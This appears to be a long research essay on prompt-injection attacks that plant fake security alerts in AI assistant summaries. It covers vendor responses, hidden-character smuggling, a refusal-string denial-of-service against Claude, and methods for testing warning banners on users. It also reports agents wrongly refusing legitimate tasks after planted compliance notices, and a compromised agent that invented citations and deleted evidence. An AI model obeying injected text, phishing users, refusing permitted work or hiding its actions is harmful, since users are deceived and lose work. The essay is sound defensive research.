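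The method was already more than a year old. Capitella's *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* describes a similar attack that the security company WithSecure reported to Google in May 2024. An email instructed Gemini to search the mailbox for a secret, such as a recovery code, and encode it as a disguise. Gemini then ended its summary by offering an upgrade to a new version and asking the user to submit the encoded secret as an "activation code". The offer stood apart from the summary and looked like a genuine message from Gemini.

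The attack relied on deceiving the user because Google had blocked easier ways to steal the data. When the testers tried to send the secret out in an image's web address, Gemini ended the chat with an error, and they couldn't get it to write links containing the secret either. As developers block automatic methods, attackers have more reason to ask the user for help, and a security alert is a good pretext.

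In 2026 the security company Permiso produced false alerts in two other assistants. In Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, Copilot wrote an ordinary email summary and added a warning about an unrecognized sign-in, with a link. Copilot in Teams followed the injected instructions most readily, while the versions in Outlook were more cautious, a difference few users would expect.

Permiso's *ChatGPhish* did much the same with web pages. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarize a page, the answer ended with a notice about a new device on their account. The notice could contain a QR code, which moved the user to a phone, where the computer's protections don't apply. Nothing in the answer showed that the notice's link or QR code came from the page.

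These demonstrations prove that the attack is possible, but none of them measured how many users would believe the alert.

### How the makers responded

Google told WithSecure that the 2024 attack was an "abuse risk" and that it would not fix the problem for now. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish abuse risks from security vulnerabilities, which require a fix. An abuse risk is often inherent in a useful feature, so Google aims to limit misuse on a large scale.

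In response to the 2025 demonstration, Google said it had updated its models to recognize injected instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025).

Google declined to act on a related report from the security company FireTail. FireTail's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a calendar invitation containing characters that people can't see but a language model can read. Gemini gave the user a false organizer and meeting link, even if the user had not accepted the invitation. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reply that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works only by deceiving a person.

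FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, objected that removing social engineering risks does make users safer, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. Snider has the better argument. No product can prevent every deception, but this one depended on Gemini giving details that differed from what the user saw on screen. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude had already blocked the trick by cleaning the text before the model read it.

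Google's position seems to have changed little since. In October 2025 it published new rules for rewarding people who report flaws in its AI products. According to SecurityWeek, they cover phishing through persistent code that an attacker plants on a Google-branded site and that reaches other users, so a false alert in one person's summary would probably not qualify. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (January 2026) listed Gemini as vulnerable to another trick, hiding text inside an emoji. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the July 2025 demonstration on the current Gemini, so it isn't clear how well Google's update works.

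Microsoft treated the false alerts in Copilot as a vulnerability. It reproduced them within five days of Permiso's report and finished releasing a patch on March 11, 2026. OpenAI could not reproduce the problem in Permiso's first report about ChatGPT. It marked a revised report as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier one. Permiso's timeline ends on May 29 and doesn't mention a fix.

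### Parts of the screen that a page can't reach

Browser makers had to deal with imitation much earlier. Their main rule is to put trusted information in parts of the window where a web page can't draw, such as the address bar. A page can still display a picture of a whole browser window, with a fake address bar showing a bank's real address.

Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) tested this trick in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* by asking 27 people to classify 12 websites as legitimate or fraudulent. People couldn't tell where the secure, trusted area ended, and the fake windows were as effective as lookalike addresses, the best other technique in the study. A special sign in the address bar for companies that had passed extra checks did not help people recognize either attack.

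Fake virus alerts don't need a fake address bar. A web page displays what looks like a Windows warning with a phone number for help, and the person who answers asks for payment or access to the computer. The false Gemini alert is the same fraud in an AI assistant's output. Microsoft tells Windows users that its genuine error messages never include a phone number, which gives people a way to recognize a fake without knowing how the browser window works.

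The browsers' own full-page warnings also appear in the area where pages can draw, so a scammer can copy them. But an exact copy is of little use, because the genuine warning only urges people to leave. To profit, the scammer has to add something, such as a phone number or a download.

### Chat windows, voice assistants and copied answers

A chat window has areas that the model can't write in. The app draws the top bar, the menus and the box where the user types, and it can also open a dialog or send a notification through the operating system, as Microsoft's Defender does. However, Gemini's yellow banner appears where the user expects an answer, so people learn to look for security messages in a place that attackers can influence.

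Attackers can also use the formatting available to assistants, such as bold text, warning symbols and links. If an app displays images from outside addresses, as ChatGPT did in Permiso's tests, an attacker could presumably insert a picture of the genuine banner.

A voice assistant has no screen area to reserve. If it reads every message in the same voice, a false alert sounds like a real one. The maker could reserve a sound that the model can't produce and play it before genuine alerts, but listeners would have to notice when it didn't play. It would be safer to send any alert that needs a response to the user's phone and say in the spoken answer only that something is missing.

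When someone copies an answer into another app, they lose any protection around it, including the genuine banner, which isn't part of the text. A false alert written into the answer is copied with it. A colleague who receives the copy can't check where the alert originally appeared, so the only remedy is to keep false alerts out of the answer.

### Making false alerts easier to recognize

Always putting genuine notices in the same place, outside the answer, takes little work and gives careful users something to check. It probably won't protect many other users. People in Whalen and Inkpen's study hardly ever clicked the browser's padlock, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' study accepted a picture of an address bar as real. Nobody appears to have tested fixed placement with an AI assistant.

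The product can also reserve a visual style for the banner that the model can't generate. The product's own code would draw the banner's colored box and icon, and the answer area would not display colored boxes or outside images. But the product can't reserve the banner's wording, because a model can write any sentence.

Banks once asked each customer to choose a picture and then showed it on the login page, since a fake site wouldn't know which picture to show. In a 2007 study, Schechter and colleagues replaced these pictures with a maintenance message. Of the 25 participants using their own accounts, 23 entered their passwords anyway. A secret mark on genuine banners would probably fail for the same reason, since it protects only people who notice that it is missing.

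Checking the assistant's answer before the user sees it doesn't depend on the user noticing anything. Figueroa recommends scanning summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and flagging or removing them. The proposal did not include a test, and Google has not published figures for its own update. Such a filter would raise false alarms, because a dentist's email contains a phone number and a real bank alert contains urgent language. It could also miss the WithSecure attack, which offered an upgrade and needed no phone number or link.

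A better version would look for sentences that claim to come from the assistant's maker or that report a problem with the user's account. For phone numbers and links, the product could search the email, including text hidden from human readers, for the same number or address and add a label such as "This number came from the email, not from Google." In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Andi Ahmeti, who found both of Permiso's attacks, describes the ChatGPT flaw as a "trust boundary problem" more than a problem with the model. Such labels would restore some of that boundary, though an attacker could evade a simple search by having the model assemble the number from pieces.

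The most promising rule for users is that a genuine notice never gives a phone number or asks for a password or code. It resembles Microsoft's rule for Windows, and users can follow it without knowing the screen layout. It would expose both the 2024 and the 2025 attack on Gemini. No published experiment appears to show how many users of AI assistants would remember it when faced with an alarming message.

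Links are harder to rule out, because Gemini's own banner has a "Learn more" link. Google could remove the link and move the explanation to the app's help menu. Even fewer people would then read it, but users could learn that any link in a security message is suspicious.

The rule also can't stop false reassurance, which doesn't have to include a request to the user. For example, an attacker could add a claim to the summary that Google has checked the email and found it safe. The maker should therefore never certify a message as safe, and should tell users that it never does.

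Google's help articles don't contain any such rule, and the one for Gemini in Workspace doesn't explain how to recognize a genuine warning. Google could easily add a sentence, but few people would see it, and general explanations can backfire. In Jackson and colleagues' study, reading a help file about the browser's security features made people more likely to accept both real and fake sites as legitimate when no phishing warning appeared. A single rule about phone numbers and passwords may work better than a description of the banner, especially if the product shows the rule when someone first uses summaries.

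### Setting off the detector on purpose

If an attacker sends a crude injection in their own email, Gemini should leave out only that email. To suppress someone else's message, the attacker has to get text into it, or into something the product checks together with it. Someone who opposes a contract could add hidden text to the shared draft so that colleagues' assistants refuse to summarize it. An injection in a reply might also suppress a long email thread if the product checks the whole thread together instead of each message separately. Google doesn't specify which it does.

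Triggering the banner on purpose is easier than evading the detector. The detector BrowseSafe-Guard caught nearly all ordinary injections, so an attacker could usually trigger a banner by copying a well-known injection. Improving the detector makes this attack more reliable.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated this attack against Gemini, so for now it is only an inference from Google's published design. In the closest test on a similar product, Permiso's first and most obvious injection made Copilot refuse to summarize the email. The researchers had written that email themselves, so the test shows that planted text can block a summary, but not that an outsider can suppress another person's message.

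Attackers have done something similar to Claude. Anthropic publishes a test string that makes the model stop, so developers can check how their software handles a refusal. *Blocking Claude* reported that the string also ended conversations when Claude read it on a web page, if the page formatted it as code. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) describes an agent that regularly fetched its own Wikipedia talk page, where someone had left the string. Each session stopped without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026.

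The string triggered a built-in test function, which is more predictable than a detector that has to judge the text. But the case shows that people will sabotage an assistant if they can do it with just a comment on a public page. The case is also a good argument for telling the user, since a notice naming the talk page would have saved most of those twelve hours.

A planted warning can also persuade the model to hold back when there is no detector. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, added a false notice of a compliance hold, labeled as unverified, to material that agents read during 51 simulated office tasks. The table shows how often an agent completed a task without the notice but failed the same task with it.

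| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

A team that responds to injections by telling its model to be more cautious may therefore make this attack much easier. The exact rates are uncertain because each agent tried each task only once. Even without the notice, GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks when told to be cautious, so the notice didn't cause every failure.

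Xiao then told the agents to check a warning against official records before obeying it. Compared with the cautious instructions, completion rates on 15 document tasks rose from 13% to 100% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. However, Xiao had labeled the sources by how much the agent should trust them, and an email assistant would have to determine that without labels.

*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes "blocker" documents that stop a system from answering one chosen question about a collection of files. Each document begins with that question, so the system retrieved it more than 97% of the time for that question and never for unrelated ones. Users are less likely to suspect an attack when an assistant fails on a single question than when it stops working altogether.

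Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* that about 30 characters of harmless-looking text could make Llama Guard 3, a filter for unsafe content, block over 97% of legitimate requests. This result is less relevant to email because the attacker needed to know the filter's internal parameters and insert the text into the template for the user's own requests.

Product teams will find little ready-made protection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defenses and found that all of them try to stop attackers from changing what an agent does, but none protects the agent's availability (its ability to keep working).

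The simplest precaution is to remove as little as possible. The product should check each message in a thread separately, and leave out one comment instead of the whole document when it can do so safely. A notice that names the missing item and lets the user open it reduces the harm further, because the attacker can then delay the user by a few minutes but can't hide the message. If the same person's text keeps triggering the detector in other people's documents, the product should alert the security staff.

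An attacker could also send dozens of crude injections so that the victim learns to ignore the banner before the real attack arrives. No one appears to have reported such an attack, but it would exploit the same habituation and distrust that false alarms cause. Combining all detections from one unknown sender into a single line would make this tactic much less effective.

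## Testing a banner on people who use AI assistants

The experiment closest to a test of an AI banner compared three kinds of warning shown to people working with a compromised agent. Its design has flaws that a team running its own test should avoid.

### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

For *Are You Sure?*, published in February 2026, Li and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person spent about 40 minutes on three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip, while an AI agent did much of the work. Every task contained an attack on the agent. Five attacks used ordinary injected instructions, and a sixth began with a malicious email.

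Each participant saw one of three warnings. The first was a disclaimer at the start of the session. The second was a small icon and reminder with every answer. The third was an alert that appeared when the agent produced something suspicious, and it halted the task until the participant acknowledged it.

The experiment tested whether a warning helps people catch an attack that the product has failed to stop. None of its warnings worked like Gemini's banner, because the agent had already obeyed the attacker and the product had removed nothing. The experiment is therefore more relevant to standing labels and to requests for approval, such as Claude in Chrome's.

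In a questionnaire, researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. The researchers counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing, then used participants' written descriptions to judge whether they had identified the attack.

The rate of noticing was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Participants correctly identified the attack 2.7% of the time with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of the disclaimer group recalled seeing it, so most of them were effectively working without a warning.

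The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | What the compromised agent did | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Turned off its search tool and invented citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | Wrote "Universität" for "University" | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | Sent private information to the attacker and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |
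| Travel | Added $10 to a competitor's fare | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much effort checking takes. People can easily spot a German word in an English letter or click on a citation, but they can't tell that a fare is false without looking it up elsewhere. The researchers conclude that a warning should both interrupt people and make the problem easy to verify.

Another possible explanation for the email result is that the agent deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, so even a careful person had little left to find. A product can solve that problem by showing its own record of what the agent sent, which the attacker can't delete.

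The email figure is also very uncertain. If the alert group was spread evenly over the tasks, only about 20 people did each one, and the 15% for email is three people. With so few, the true rate could be from about 5% to 36%. The improvement in web search is large enough to be convincing even with 20 people.

### Problems with the figures

The paper gives two incompatible sets of group sizes. According to the text, the researchers randomly assigned 101 people to the disclaimer, 103 to the reminder and 99 to the alert. In the tables, the groups are 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, the researchers did not split people evenly, and the groups may have differed in more than size. Some of the statistics also conflict. For example, according to the text, people who noticed an attack had been significantly more vigilant beforehand (p = 0.045), but the table gives p = 0.054, which is not significant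 at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The headline rates are also easy to misread because they appear to be shares of tasks, not of people. The paper's abstract gives 8.6% as the share of participants who perceived the attacks, but that can't be a share of 183 people, since 15 people would be 8.2% and 16 would be 8.7%. It matches 47 of 549 completed tasks, at three per person. By the same reasoning, the other two rates are 36 and 45 of 180 tasks. Over the whole study, 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, noticed something at least once.

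The reminder and the alert both did clearly better than the disclaimer on those counts. The five-point difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim that a warning has to interrupt people.

Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox": technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants. With the disclaimer, the rates were 6.8% for professionals and 9.6% for the others, a difference that could again be due to chance. The evidence is better that people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed fewer attacks than those without one (4.6% against 10.7%). A team should therefore not assume that a warning that works on its engineers will work on everyone, or the reverse.

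A more basic problem is that every task contained an attack. Some people will answer "Unsure" about a good summary, and the experiment couldn't measure how many without attack-free tasks. If 5% would do so, more than half of the disclaimer group's 8.6% would have nothing to do with the attack. Every alert was also correct, so the experiment can't show how people respond to false alarms, which would be most of the alerts they see at published error rates.

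An alert may also lead people to answer "Yes" just because they have read that something is wrong. But that can't be the whole effect, because with the alert, people identified the attack in about two thirds of the cases they noticed, compared with one third with the disclaimer.

The published questionnaire for the cover letter task may have revealed the experiment's purpose. Participants answered a question about what they had noticed, then read that one letter contained manipulated content and answered a question about how serious that was. Anyone who read this before starting another task would have been on guard during that task. The paper doesn't make clear when participants saw the questionnaire.

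The order of those questions also undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Participants rated the attack on a medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. The researchers infer that people know which tasks are risky and still don't act more safely. But if the medical questionnaire followed the same order, people gave that rating after learning about the attack, so the rating doesn't show what they were thinking while they worked.

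Finally, the experiment didn't measure whether people who noticed an attack went on to protect themselves. More than 90% of those who saw the reminder or alert and noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future, but they said so minutes after being fooled or nearly fooled, and their caution may not last.

### Warnings that increased trust

Some participants trusted AI agents more after the session because the agent had shown warnings. This was most common among people who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack. One of them, an IT professional, said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Others took the warnings as a sign that someone was monitoring the system properly.

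Feeling reassured by a banner is reasonable up to a point. A product that warns about attacks probably has better security than one that doesn't, and when Gemini shows its banner, it has kept something out of the answer. But people may also trust answers the detector got wrong. In the experiment, participants felt reassured by an alert about an attack that was succeeding in front of them.

The size of the effect is hard to judge. Every group saw some kind of warning, so part of the increase in trust may have come from using a helpful agent for 40 minutes. The researchers asked about trust before the session, but afterward they asked people how much their trust had changed, so the answers depend on people remembering how they felt earlier. The question was also about AI systems in general.

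User satisfaction is an even poorer guide. In the alert group, people who missed the attack rated the session more pleasant than people who noticed it (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5), so a team that chose its banner by satisfaction scores could pick one that people overlook. Li and colleagues also cite high recommendation scores as evidence that people accept interruptions, but those scores measured whether participants would recommend the experiment as a way to raise awareness of AI safety.

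### Other experiments with AI users

Several newer experiments avoid some of these problems, although none of them tests a banner about content that the product has removed.

Two studies included a group that saw no warning. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), all participants talked to the same manipulative AI, but only some saw notes in the chat that pointed out its tactics. The researchers measured participants' trust in AI assistants before the conversation and their trust in that particular assistant afterward.

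*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gave a general warning to randomly chosen people before they talked to an AI that tried to change their opinions. In one of its studies, a third group also learned about the AI's specific motives. According to its title, the warning helped, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that an opening disclaimer worked poorly.

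However, one study measured whether people's beliefs changed, while the other measured whether people spotted a particular manipulation. A general warning might make someone harder to persuade without helping them notice that a fare is $10 too high. The persuasion warning also came just before a single conversation, while the disclaimer's effect had to last through three unrelated tasks.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) separately measures which manipulative messages people flag during a conversation, whether they go along with the AI's suggestions, and how much manipulation they think there was when they look back. A single question would mix these outcomes together. The questions about trust come last so that they don't make people suspicious during the task.

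*When AI Persuades* (2026) includes the harmless cases that Li and colleagues left out. Its participants see both correct answers with valid explanations and wrong answers in the same format. Comparing the two shows whether people trust the wrong answers more than they should, which an experiment with only wrong answers can't show.

A study can also compare each person's performance with and without an agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an OpenAI agent. The websites contained dark patterns, design tricks that steer people into choices they didn't intend. The researchers didn't tell participants what the study was about.

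In *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026), three people without expertise approved 69% to 77% of the malicious steps that an agent asked them about. Three people are too few to establish a rate, but the result fits Anthropic's much larger experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command.

### Why laboratory rates mislead

Laboratory studies of browser warnings exaggerated how often people take risks, and their results sometimes conflicted on which warning was better. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) tested certificate warnings on the websites of participants' own banks. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative group in *On the challenges in usable security lab studies*. Akhawe and Felt summarize the click-through rates from both studies.

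| Study | Firefox 3 or 3.5 | Internet Explorer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunshine and colleagues | 55% | 90% |
| Sotirakopoulos and colleagues | 80% | 72% |

Firefox's warning did far better in the first study and slightly worse in the second, although researchers often defend laboratory experiments by saying that the comparison between designs is valid even if the exact rates may be wrong. The participants and Firefox versions differed, so this isn't a clean contradiction, but it is a good reason not to choose between two banners based on one small test.

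Both Firefox rates are also well above the 33% that Akhawe and Felt recorded in the field for a later warning with the same layout. The later warning's new wording may explain part of the difference, and the laboratory setting probably explains some of the rest.

Asking people what they would do at home doesn't solve the problem. *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), a post by LERSSE, the research group that did the replication, describes a large gap between what participants did in the laboratory and what they said they would do in everyday life. The participants attributed the gap to the laboratory setting, but people may also like to describe themselves as careful. Sunshine and colleagues found a similar gap. Fewer than half of the 409 people in their online survey said they would continue past the warnings, while most of their laboratory participants did.

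In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) directly tested whether people are less careful with someone else's money. They asked 67 customers of one bank to look up account information. Some used their own accounts, while others played a doctor and used a test account. Some of the role-players also read that the doctor was worried about his password. At the last login, a full-page certificate warning replaced the password page.

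| Group | Entered a password despite the warning |
|---|---|
| Role-playing | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Role-playing, told to care about security | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Own account | 8 of 22 (36%) |

People using their own accounts behaved significantly more safely than the two role-playing groups combined, who entered the password 63% of the time. They did not differ significantly from the ordinary role-players alone, so the evidence for the effect is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Telling people to care about security did not make them behave more safely.

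The own-account rate may also be too high. Schechter and colleagues excluded three people from that group who said they had entered their passwords, because the computer had no record of it. If those three had turned back, the rate would be 32%. This mismatch is also a reason to log what people do, since they may misreport it even minutes later.

Using real accounts doesn't remove every bias. In *Commentary on new usable security research*, Patrick argued that the study still overestimated how often people ignore security signs in real life, because the researchers misunderstood the psychology of taking part in research. A participant in a university classroom may reasonably assume that the university would not let anyone steal their password.

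Testing an AI banner in a laboratory can distort the results in both directions, and the team can't assume that the errors cancel out. People paid to complete a task may look at the screen more closely than they would on a busy morning, so the banner would seem more noticeable than it is. They also risk nothing by opening a suspicious attachment on a borrowed computer, which would make the banner seem less persuasive than it is.

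### A test for a notice with no button

The test has to measure what people do after the banner appears. The main comparison should be with a group whose assistant silently removes the emails that would trigger the banner. Comparing the banner with an unprotected assistant would count the detector's effect as the banner's.

In the first stage, researchers can use an invented inbox and tell participants that the study is about how useful the summaries are. Each person asks the assistant for eight summaries, then works in the inbox itself, paying invoices and answering messages. The inbox work is essential because the dangerous email is still in the inbox.

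| Summaries | Silent group sees | Banner group sees | What the team records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary ones | No notice | No notice | How often people check the originals |
| One with a malicious email removed | No notice | The banner | Whether people later open its link or attachment |
| One with a harmless email wrongly removed | No notice | The banner | Whether people find the email and meet its deadline |
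| One with a missed attack that changes an amount | No notice | No notice | Whether people check the amount before paying |

The order should vary from person to person, because someone who has just seen a false alarm may treat the next banner differently. Clicking the link in the malicious email, opening its attachment or following its payment instructions should count as a failure, but not simply opening the email, since a person may do that to report it.

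To measure whether people notice the banner, the team asks everyone after the inbox work whether the assistant left anything out of its summaries. Some people in the silent group, who saw no notice, will still say yes, and the share who do is an estimate of how much of the banner group's rate is guesswork. If 45% of the banner group and 10% of the silent group say yes, the banner probably accounts for about 35 percentage points.

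*Comprehension.* People in the banner group then describe, in their own words, what happened to the missing email, what could be dangerous about it and what they should do. Two graders should score the answers without knowing which version of the banner each participant saw. They should separately count participants who think the assistant has made the email safe.

To measure the response to false alarms, the team compares how people treat the malicious email and the harmless one. If people avoid both equally, they are obeying the banner without getting better at judging emails, as happened with the strongest link warnings in Petelka and colleagues' 2025 experiment. If they avoid the malicious attachment and still meet the harmless email's deadline, the banner is working. The silent group shows how many people would have missed that deadline without a notice.

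*Trust in answers without a banner.* The altered amount tests whether the banner makes people less careful when it doesn't appear. Warnings on false headlines made people slightly less careful about headlines without warnings, and the banner has a similar effect if fewer people in the banner group check the amount. Participants can rate their trust at the end, as in *AI Watchdog*, but what they did with the invoice is better evidence.

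Schechter and colleagues followed a useful ethical rule of deceiving participants only by making them feel less secure than they were. Showing a banner on a harmless email follows this rule, but showing an attack without a banner breaks it, because people then feel safer than they are. The team should therefore include missed attacks only in an invented inbox and explain them to participants afterward.

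The second stage should take place in people's own accounts and last at least three weeks. Vance and colleagues needed that long to follow the decline in people's responses to app warnings, and a 40-minute session can't reproduce it. The team randomly assigns users to the banner or to silent removal and records what they do with the flagged emails. It should tell everyone in advance that the assistant may leave out messages, and give the silent group a list of removed emails at the end of each day, so that no one loses a contract because of a false alarm. The list is worth including even though it will make the two groups a little more alike.

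A company that runs the assistant but not the mailbox can't see whether someone later opens an attachment. It would have to partner with a company that runs the mailbox or rely on the first stage.

Logs don't show whether people understood the banner or why they ignored it. Akhawe and Felt suggest *experience sampling*, in which participants answer a few questions soon after an event in their normal work. They also advise asking about unrelated features, because people who realize the study is about security may become more careful.

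The team should check what its logs count as a displayed banner. Akhawe and Felt's first measurement for Firefox included certificate warnings inside small frames embedded in other pages, where users might never see them. The click-through rate was 4.3% overall but 33.0% for warnings that filled the whole tab. Counting banners that load below the visible part of a phone screen would cause a similar error, so the log should record only banners that were on the screen for at least a second.

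Testing a banner on employees or on volunteers who use early releases is convenient but risky, because they may not behave like ordinary users. In 2013, users of Chrome's nightly test version bypassed malware warnings 54.8% of the time, compared with 23.2% for users of the ordinary version. Li and colleagues' participants were not typical either. Almost 40% worked in technical jobs, none used a phone for the tasks, and the researchers excluded nine people for finishing too quickly. Hurried people are among those who most need to notice a banner, so a team should keep them in its results unless they plainly didn't do the work.

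### How many people the test needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference the team wants to detect. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, with equal groups, the number of people in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that if the two warnings were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the test will find it four times in five.

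For Li and colleagues' disclaimer and reminder, p₁ is 0.086, p₂ is 0.20 and p̄ is 0.143. The part in square brackets is about 1.38. Squaring it gives 1.91, and dividing that by 0.114² gives 147 people per group.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. Distinguishing the reminder's 20% from the alert's 25% would take about 1,094 people per group, but the tables show only 60 in each. Each person completed three tasks, but researchers learn less from three answers by one person than from one answer by each of three people, because someone who is suspicious in one task is likely to be suspicious in the next.

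The team should choose one main outcome before it starts, or it will be tempted to report whichever measure came out best. The most important outcome is whether people take a harmful step with the malicious email. To detect a drop from 30% in the silent group to 20% with the banner, the team would need about 294 people per group. Testing several versions of the banner would also require more people. With three planned comparisons and a stricter significance level to account for them, the 147 people per group in the first example would become about 197.

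A small test is especially bad at showing that the banner does no harm. Suppose each group has 147 people, and half of each group check the altered amount. Even though the rates are identical, the banner could have reduced checking by as much as 11 percentage points without the test detecting it.

The field stage needs the most people because real attacks are rare. Suppose 2% of people whose assistant silently removed a malicious email would later open its attachment, and the banner would halve that rate. Detecting the difference would take about 2,300 people per group, all of whom had received a real attack. At the rate found on web pages, a heavy user's assistant encounters an injection about once every 20 months, so a one-month test would need roughly 46,000 people per group. It would need more if many of the injections were harmless pranks.

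Google could run a test of that size in Gmail. A smaller company could study false alarms in its field test, since they will be plentiful. It could measure responses to attacks by sending harmless imitations to organizations that agree to take part. Many employers already test their staff with simulated phishing, and adding a line of hidden text for the assistant would take little extra work.
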